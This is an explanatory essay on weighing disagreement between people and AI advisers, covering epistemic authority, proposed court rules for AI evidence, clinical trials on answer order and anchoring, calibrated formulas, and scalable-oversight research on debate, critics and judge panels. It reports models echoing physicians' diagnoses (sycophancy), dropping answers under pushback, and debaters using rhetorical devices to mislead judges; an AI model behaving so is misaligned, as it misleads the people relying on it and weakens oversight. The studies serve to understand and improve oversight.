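Thomas Kelly's main objection to splitting the difference is that it ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend calculated correctly and the other made a mistake, both would still have to move equally far toward each other's answers. According to the steadfast view, the friend who reasoned correctly may keep her answer. But the friend who made the mistake probably also thinks she reasoned correctly, so both will keep their answers.

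The conciliatory view requires giving two opinions equal weight only when the people who hold them are equally likely to be right. When the 80% accurate person and the 90% accurate model disagree, it advises giving the model's answer a 69% chance of being correct. A juror who has no view of their own can't stand firm, so they have to interpret the expert's firmness instead. Kahneman's experience in the army suggests that a person's certainty is weak evidence that they are right.

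### Should an authority replace one's own judgment?

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when an authority clearly knows more than a person does, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons. For example, a patient who accepts her doctor as an authority on a rash should set aside her own theory that laundry detergent caused it, rather than combine it with the doctor's view, because she will be right more often if she just believes the doctor.

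Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside can't notice when the authority says something outrageous. Setting those reasons aside also doesn't help her choose between two authorities who contradict each other. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers whose opinions count as evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, alongside everything else a person knows.

Defenders of replacement can answer that people who keep weighing their own reasons will override better judges too often. In the earlier example, when the 80% accurate person and the 98% accurate model disagreed, the person was right only about 8% of the time. People may also count the same reason twice, for example if the doctor has already considered the detergent.

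Each argument seems right about a different kind of reason for disagreeing. A patient who disagrees because of a symptom she has already described should give that symptom little extra weight. But if she stopped taking her pills last week and nobody has asked about it, she has evidence the doctor lacks, like the man's broken leg in Meehl's example. She should first tell the doctor or the model and see whether the advice changes.

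A newer dispute is whether an AI can be an authority at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack however accurate they are. They allow that a person and an AI system can together form an expert if the person has properly integrated the system into their own thinking. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), argues that a system without beliefs or intentions could still be an authority. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes proposals to define experts purely by the social function they serve, which would seem to allow a machine that serves this function to count as an expert.

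Someone who only needs the right answer has good reason to trust a reliable model, whatever philosophers call it. Understanding could still matter in practice if it helps an adviser notice that a case is unusual. Researchers can test this by measuring how often a model gives a warning before it makes a mistake.

### What courts require of experts

Courts face Goldman's problem every day, and American courts have partly solved it by having a judge screen expert evidence before jurors hear it. From 1923, judges asked whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to also consider whether others can test the method and have tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed, and its known or potential error rate. None of these criteria, including general acceptance, is decisive.

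Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires an expert witness to have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a 2023 amendment wrote this standard into the rule because many courts had been leaving the requirements for jurors to weigh.

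Studies of jurors suggest why screening is useful. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a recorded trial about whether a chemical had caused a worker's illness. Stronger credentials made the worker's expert more persuasive only when his testimony was complex. Jurors apparently turned to credentials when they could not follow the content. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials, who said they had considered both the content and the expert presenting it, including how clearly the expert explained things. Jurors may not know what influenced them, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the experiment. Neither study suggests that jurors ignore content they can understand, so a language model could mislead people by making a mistaken analysis easy to follow.

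Rule 702 covers AI when a testifying expert relies on it, but it is less clear about a witness who merely reports a machine's output. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of someone presenting facial recognition results who just "pressed the button".

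A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to AI output offered as evidence. Under the committee's revised draft from May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, an expert can still support the result with studies showing that the system has a low error rate.

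The note also raises the concern that opponents can't cross-examine a machine. A lawyer could question a chatbot, but the answers might not help. When Lopez and colleagues' simulated clinician argued against GPT-4o's diagnoses, the model abandoned right and wrong ones almost equally often, so a good cross-examiner could probably have discredited it whether or not its diagnosis was right.

Rule 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version, over the Justice Department's dissent, and public comment ended in February 2026. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive the comment period, though the committee revised it in May 2026 and decided to consult technology experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that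 any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

Even if the rule never takes effect, the draft's questions are useful to anyone choosing between a person and a model, because eloquence doesn't help an adviser answer them. Error rates on similar cases are the best evidence. The next best is whether the advisers who agree could have caught each other's mistakes. Advisers' interests are worth knowing but hard to uncover, and the value of credentials depends on what the examiners tested, since an essay exam partly rewards eloquence. A manager can start recording how disagreements turn out. A patient can ask whether the second doctor had already seen the chatbot's answer, and whether anyone has tested the chatbot on patients like her.

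## Does it help to judge first and keep the two opinions apart?

A doctor who has already read a chatbot's answer may find it hard to form a separate opinion. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to the first number or answer they encounter. The doctor may consider only whether to keep the model's diagnosis and never think of another. An obvious precaution is to have people write down their own answer before they see the model's.

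Seeing the model's answer first can make a person more accurate but less useful as a check on the model. In the earlier example, the person is 80% accurate, the model is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. If they answer 100 yes-or-no questions separately, the person contradicts the model on 8 of its 10 mistakes. If the person instead sees the model's answer first and adopts it on half of the questions, their accuracy rises to 85%, but they contradict only 4 of the 10 mistakes. When the two agree, they are then right 93% of the time instead of 97%.

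Separate opinions also produce more mistaken objections, 18 in this example instead of 9. Keeping the opinions separate improves the final decision only if whoever settles the disagreements can tell the correct objections from the mistaken ones.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's assessment together with the image, while others saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. The group that saw the AI's assessment from the start did only marginally better, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because it also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Answering first seems to have anchored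 radiologists to their own diagnoses instead of the AI's. But the order hardly mattered for life-threatening findings, which suggests that radiologists looked harder when more was at stake.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing how they were produced.

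The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted in the case along with their answers. The system replied with its own analysis and a synthesis that showed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The AI-first group could ask for a synthesis too. Physicians in both groups could then discuss the case with the system before submitting their final answers.

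Physicians who first answered with ordinary resources scored 75%, then 82% after using the AI. Those who started with the AI scored 85%. The trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more between the two orders, so the 3-point difference is weak evidence that starting with the AI is better. No group took a second look at the case without AI, so some of the 7-point gain may have come from the second look itself.

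The AI-first group did have a clearer advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. It scored 8.9% better on these, with a plausible range of about 1% to 16%. In the AI-second group, the score for these decisions rose in 36% of cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 8%, nearly always by one point out of four. The 8% counts all cases, including those where the physician's first answer was already wrong or the AI gave good advice, so it doesn't measure how often physicians wrongly deferred to the AI. The AI-first group has no equivalent figure because its physicians never recorded an answer before seeing the AI's.

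It is also unclear how far the physicians scored below the AI. The paper reports the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, with a median of 89.5% in the discussion. An earlier version, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), also reports both 90% and 87%. The 90% may be the median, rounded up. All these figures are based on 30 of the AI's responses, and the AI's score did not differ significantly from that of either group.

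In the trial by Goh and colleagues, an unmodified GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues found a larger improvement on the same cases and credit their design. But their physicians had more experience with AI, and the procedure gave them a full analysis of each case. That analysis alone could explain much of the gain, even if the synthesis added nothing.

### The model can anchor too

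When the doctor went first, GPT-4's answers tended to move toward the doctor's. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues checked 29 encounters from each group. When the model had the physician's answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of encounters. When it did not, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician with the same case in 3% of encounters. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

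The sample covers only two of the six cases, and the model may have included some of the physician's ideas to discuss them. Still, a physician who sees all three of their own diagnoses in the model's answer will naturally take this as confirmation, when the model may only have repeated them. Repeating a user's ideas in this way is a less obvious form of the sycophancy that models show when a user argues with them.

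Software could keep the doctor's answer from influencing the model by storing the model's answer before revealing the doctor's. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026), a professor of medicine, proposes a test for hospitals buying a diagnostic tool. The physician and the AI would each record an impression before seeing the other's, and the vendor would then have to show what happens when they disagree.

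The synthesis is a separate concern because the model, one of the two parties, wrote it. The model chose how to describe the disagreement and which weaknesses to mention in each diagnosis. A model that argues better than it judges could win the dispute here, even if the two opinions were formed independently. We can't tell from the trial whether this happened, since no group saw the two lists side by side without the model's commentary. The system left out the joint analysis in 10% of AI-second cases, but that is only about 15 cases, too few for a useful comparison.

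### When the AI gets worse

GPT-4 did better than most of the physicians in that trial, so its influence usually improved their scores. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead tested an AI whose advice got worse during the study. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

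Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before classifying each sound. The other half recorded their own classification first and could then revise it. Accuracy after advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Recording a judgment first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the others.

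Participants lost accuracy when they revised their answers. Their first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks. In the last block, the AI contradicted every right answer, so each change from a right answer was wrongful deference. For instance, if participants were right 75% of the time before seeing the advice, a drop to 52% means they gave up about three in ten of their right answers.

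They had some reason to. If a person is right 75% of the time, an AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. Participants received no feedback, and their confidence in their own first answers fell even though their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

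The number of disagreements should have alerted the participants. A 75% accurate person would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 3 sounds in 10, but with an AI that is always wrong on 7 or 8. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without a prompt, and 18 did when asked directly. A hospital that stored its doctors' first answers could notice such a change across all of them, even if each doctor attributed the disagreements to their own mistakes.

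Complacency is a familiar explanation for missed failures. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes it as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. Complacency could explain why participants did not notice the decline. But it does not explain well why those who judged first gave up correct answers, since they had listened carefully enough to get them right.

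Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine, recommends that doctors form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to design tools that let them do so. The two trials mostly show the limits of this advice. Judging first can protect the doctor's first answer from anchoring, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether the AI is right when it disagrees. Doctors may even do slightly worse by holding on to their own view when the AI is usually right, as in Everett's trial. If the AI is usually wrong, a good first answer is valuable, but only if the doctor keeps it.

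### A first answer that survives

Doctors don't always give up their first answers so easily. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 doctors. In one group, 53 doctors listed up to three diagnoses, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. The other 44 worked without AI. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer 85 times out of 178 (48%). Of the 69 right first answers that were followed by a wrong suggestion, only one became wrong.

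The 69 appear to be all the right first answers in the group, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the 1.5% rate of wrongful deference may overstate how well the doctors recognized wrong suggestions. If GPT-5's suggestion was wrong in only ten of these cases, the rate was 10%. The doctors could also add GPT-5's diagnosis to their list without dropping their own, as could the physicians in the dermatology experiment, while participants in the heart sound experiment had to choose between two answers.

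The nephrology trial also suggests that people may not take a required first answer very seriously. Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group had the right diagnosis on its list in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. After seeing them, the AI group reached 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The AI group may have had weaker doctors by chance, or its doctors may have put less work into an answer they expected to revise. If they did put in less work, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates the benefit of AI, and the difference between 57.5% and 37.2% is a fairer estimate.

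### Making people think before they look

Asking people to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before they can rely on its advice. Other designs show the advice only on request, or load it slowly while the user works on the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such designs in 2021 and, according to Fogliato and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first.

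Other tests have found less benefit from answering first. Fogliato and colleagues describe one in which it improved predictions only marginally, and an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who answer first tend to use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed over to the other. This is only indirect evidence against judging first, because a handover isn't quite the same as writing down an answer and then revising it.

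These mixed results make sense if forcing mainly makes people yield less to the AI. Yielding less helps when the advice is often wrong and hurts when it is usually right, so the AI's accuracy in each experiment may matter more than the prompt's design. Another weakness of showing advice only on request is that people may request it nearly every time, as many did in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues.

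A system can also ask for the user's reasoning without ever giving an answer. Bihorac describes a trial of this approach with fourth-year medical students in China. A week after losing access to the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case on their own. Of those whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask their AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result depends on a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. But it suggests that practice in reasoning may help doctors enter later disagreements with the right answer more often, a benefit that the other trials did not measure.

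### Evidence without a recommendation

*From Evidence to Decision* presents an approach called evaluative AI as an alternative to both orders. The system shows evidence for and against the options without recommending one, and the person weighs the evidence. A doctor who suspects sepsis could ask which findings in the record support it and which count against it, then ask the same about heart failure.

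This removes the verdict that a person might anchor on and lets them compare the reasons for rival answers. But somebody still has to select the evidence. Even without naming a diagnosis, a system could mislead a doctor with suggestive facts, as GPT-4o did with conspiracy theories.

Hiding the recommendation also has a drawback that grows with the model's accuracy. If the model is right 98% of the time and the doctor 80%, the model's answer is probably the most useful single fact about the case. Hiding it keeps the doctor from deferring to the model when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

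### Letting a formula decide

If people judge well alone but badly once they have seen the AI model's advice, a hospital could collect the doctor's and the model's opinions separately and combine them by formula, so that a fluent argument makes no difference. But the formula can be more accurate than the better of the two only if it uses information about the particular case, such as how confident each opinion is.

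*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system of this kind. The corpus callosum connects the two halves of the brain, and in some fetuses it fails to develop. The researchers combined the AI's probability of this condition with a clinician's confidence score:

final score = *k* × AI's probability + (1 − *k*) × clinician's confidence

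They set *k* at 0.7 for junior clinicians and 0.5 for senior ones. Senior clinicians alone were 96.8% accurate, the AI alone was 97% accurate, and the two combined were 98.1% accurate. In a test of 100 cases, the 1.3-point gain over senior clinicians alone is about one case, so the result shows that the method can work but not that it reliably beats the AI.

Suppose the AI gives a fetus a 30% chance of having the condition and the clinician gives 80%, and that a combined score above 50% counts as a diagnosis. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55%, so the clinician wins. With a weight of 0.7 on the AI, it is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45%, so the AI wins. The disagreement is now settled by whoever chooses the weights instead of in conversation, and that person can consult past results and doesn't have to argue with the model.

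The formula works only if the stated confidence is well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the cases that a person or model rates at 80% should turn out to have the condition. The next table shows two disputes with equal weights, each calculated first with the stated confidence and then with the share of such cases that had the condition.

| Dispute | Numbers used | Clinician | AI | Average | Diagnosis |
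|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident clinician | Stated | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | Condition present |
| Overconfident clinician | Corrected | 70% | 20% | 45% | Condition absent |
| Overconfident AI | Stated | 80% | 2% | 41% | Condition absent |
| Overconfident AI | Corrected | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | Condition present |

In both disputes, the party that exaggerates wins. An AI that reported either 1% or 99% for every case would win almost every dispute under equal weights, because the clinician could prevail only by being at least as extreme. Overconfidence therefore gives a party undue influence in a formula, as persuasive language does in a conversation. The remedy is to replace each stated number with the frequency observed in past cases given the same number, which requires enough recorded cases from the current version of the model at each level of confidence.

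A formula also needs opinions that were formed separately. In the earlier example, the clinician said 80% and the AI said 30%, which averaged 55%. If the clinician sees the AI's number first and moves halfway towards it, she reports 55%, and the average falls to 42.5%. The diagnosis changes although nobody has learned anything new about the fetus. The AI's opinion is counted twice, which raises its weight from 50% to 75%. This is probably the best reason to have people judge first, since a formula uses the doctor's first answer even if she might lose confidence in it during a dispute.

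Fixed weights work badly, however, when the clinician has exceptional knowledge. With a weight of 0.7 on the AI, even a clinician who is 100% certain is overruled whenever the AI's probability is below about 29%. The nurse who saw the dialysis catheter would have needed a way to stop the calculation, or to add the catheter to the record and have the model assess the case again.

A hospital can use confidence to decide who handles each case instead of averaging the two opinions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed letting AI read the scans it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's advice only when they were unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse.

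This division of labour keeps the opinions apart, but it depends even more on calibration. If the AI is confident about 70 scans in 100, it makes fewer than one mistake on average when it is right on 99% of them, but seven when it is right on only 90%. No clinician has looked at those scans, so the mistakes don't lead to any disagreement.

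## Does it help to add an opposing model or more judges?

A person who can't tell whether a model is right could have a second model argue against it or ask more people to judge the dispute. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two models argue against each other. Researchers have since tested it with people and weaker models as judges, with mixed results.

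### How debate and consultancy work

A debate starts with a question and two candidate answers. Two equally capable models each argue for a different answer, usually over several rounds in which they read and attack each other's arguments. The judge then picks an answer. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the model whose answer the judge picked.

When a person disagrees with a single model, the model uses all its skill at arguing to support its own answer. In a debate, both answers have an equally skilled advocate, so any remaining advantage should come from the answers themselves. Irving and his colleagues expected the true answer to have that advantage because they thought lying was harder than refuting a lie. If one debater invents a statistic, for example, the other gains by exposing it. But exposing it helps only if the judge recognises who is right. Jiang, Chen and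 colleagues note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) that the original proposal left open whether people would understand the debates.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues the other side. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. On a question with two options, the judge's accuracy is then:

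accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

In ordinary consultancy, the model argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepts 90% of both kinds of argument scores 50%. Real advisers mostly argue for the answer they consider right, so some experiments use open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer. A judge who always believes a 90% accurate model then scores 90%. Debate can therefore beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than always believing the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method beat open consultancy.

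### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The early successes came from experiments that hid the evidence from the judge. In the design Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotes from it. The judge had not read the story and would have scored 50% by guessing. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy under these conditions. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges too, and helped them more when the researchers had made the debaters more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge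 Accuracy* (2024) that training models to win debates made an AI judge more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton gave judges the same information as the debaters, and the judges did not consistently do better with a debate than on their own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) takes this as a sign that some of debate's early gains came from debaters finding the relevant passage rather than from judges checking answers better.

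By this account, a doctor who has read the whole patient record has less to gain from a debate than one who has spent only ten minutes reading the record.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people with no special knowledge of the topics. The questions were about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, and each question had one true and one false answer. Participants chose an answer, then read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

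The published percentages imply these numbers of people:

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Gave up a right answer | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Right afterwards | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |

Consultancy led 34 people to change their answers but did not improve accuracy. The consultant presumably argued against the initial answers of about half the participants, or some 40 people. If hardly anyone dropped an answer that the consultant supported, then roughly 85% of the people it opposed switched, about as often when they had been right as when they had been wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

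Debate did much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The debate group started below 50%, so even random guessing would have raised its accuracy, but guessing would also have lost about half of the group's right answers, and the group lost only 4 of 38. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table, because the groups were so small that the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

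People's earlier beliefs mattered a great deal. Participants who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, went from 20% right before the debate to only 44% after it. Those who began with the correct general belief went from 62% to 70%, and only 2 of the 29 in this group who started with the right answer gave it up. This is encouraging for judges with some knowledge, but these participants had only picked the right one of two statements about the technology, which is far from expertise.

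### Debaters who exploit the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave human judges a harder task. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story they had not read and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or anchoring on facts from earlier in the debate. The researchers gave the device to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others.

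The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. Estimates for the four individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. If the same 8.6-point shift applied to the debates by Carro and colleagues and only the false side used the devices, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%.

Liu and colleagues selected their debates, so that figure does not describe the effect of jargon or length in general. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if the device had moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They rewrote the other debates until those passed too. Training could have a similar effect, since it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. But each debate had at most one manipulated side, whereas training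 would teach the devices to both debaters, and their effects might then cancel out.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because the experiment used only four stories and the order was the same in every version of a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

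Overall accuracy was only a little above 50%, so telling the truth gave a debater hardly any advantage. This may be because both sides had to stick to facts from the story. The side accusing an innocent person could choose and interpret incriminating facts without lying, which left its opponent no false claim to expose. The researchers had also picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, a debater who denied that supersonic passenger flight had ever worked had to explain away Concorde. The assumption that lies are hard to defend seems to hold better when the wrong answer requires a false statement than when it needs only a one-sided selection of true ones. Many medical disagreements probably allow such a selection, since a patient's record usually contains some facts that point to the wrong diagnosis.

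Recognising the manipulation helped somewhat. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. Participants who explained their verdict with physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A knowledgeable judge might do better on both counts, but none of the debate experiments described here used judges who were experts in the disputed subject.

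### What a critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge the work of stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. Unlike a debater assigned to a side, the critic could endorse the solution. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

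The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairings.

The successful pairings differed from the other two in two ways. Their critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two it was about equally good. The successful judges also checked what the critic wrote, for example by working through a proposed counterexample themselves. The unsuccessful judges took the critic's word and only summarised it. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show which difference matters more.

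In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same researchers add mathematics problems and report that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability. The results for the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment are loosely consistent with this. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them. But their human judges were presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability and still benefited, so ability can't be the only factor.

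For an expert, the first condition means that a critic helps only where it provides information the expert lacks. A doctor may learn from a critic that checks drug interactions and gain nothing from one that comments on a rash she has examined. The benefit also depends on how often the critic raises false alarms. In the earlier example, the 90% accurate model is right in 18 of its disagreements with the person and wrong in 8. Suppose the person keeps their own answer whenever the critic objects to the model's, and follows the model otherwise. Compared with always following the model, this gains 8 × *t* correct answers and loses 18 × *f*, where *t* is the share of the model's wrong answers that the critic objects to and *f* is the share of the model's right answers that it objects to.

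A critic that catches 60% of the wrong answers helps the person as long as it objects to fewer than about 27% of the right ones. With the 98% accurate model, the person is right in 1.6 disagreements and the model in 19.6, so the limit drops to about 5%. A person who checks the objections instead of counting them can tolerate more false alarms.

This checking doesn't have to take long. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique produced almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, adding rebuttals from both sides left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

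### More judges

Adding judges is an old remedy for individual error. If three people each have a chance *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. At 80% each, the majority is right 90% of the time, but at 40% each, it is right only 35% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it lowers accuracy if a persuasive model has misled most of them.

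Carro and colleagues sorted answers they had already collected into groups of three people who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The participants did not vote together. The majority was right in 62.5% of the 72 groups after the debate, up from 43% before it. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. After the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

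Weighting judgments by confidence can help when more confident people are more often right, as they were here. About 61% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

Giving every judge an equal vote can waste an expert's knowledge. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time votes with two laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 74% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. Even when both laypeople contradict the expert, the expert is right 64% of the time. Extra judges improve on a good expert only if they are nearly as good or their votes count for less.

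Discussion did not help people either. After the debate, 127 participants talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion tended to favour the majority. The researchers had instructed some copies to hold the correct general belief and others the false one. In panels of three that did not have to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

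Minority judges who were right also gave way more often than those who were wrong.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The gap in the uniform panels is suggestive at best. It was not statistically significant in an analysis that took the judges' confidence into account, and the instruction to hold a false belief may have been harder to override. The reversal in the mixed panels was clear only with seven judges. Those judges also had different personas, so it is unknown whether using different models caused the reversal. Still, nothing in the uniform panels suggests that a lone judge with the right answer has an advantage over one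 with the wrong answer. An expert who joins a panel of identical models will probably be outvoted when those models share an error.

### Letting the models settle it

Jiang and colleagues propose that the models try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. They compared this procedure with debate on 620 graduate-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for up to five rounds. In the proposed procedure, the models looked for the premise or step on which they differed, and each could switch to the other's answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate.

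The improvement is less impressive because a judge who always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have been right on 64.6% of these questions, slightly more than with either procedure. The judge also rarely had to choose between the models, which reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and nearly always accepted the answer they agreed on. In most of the 38% of cases the judge got wrong, the models had agreed on the wrong answer and the judge accepted it.

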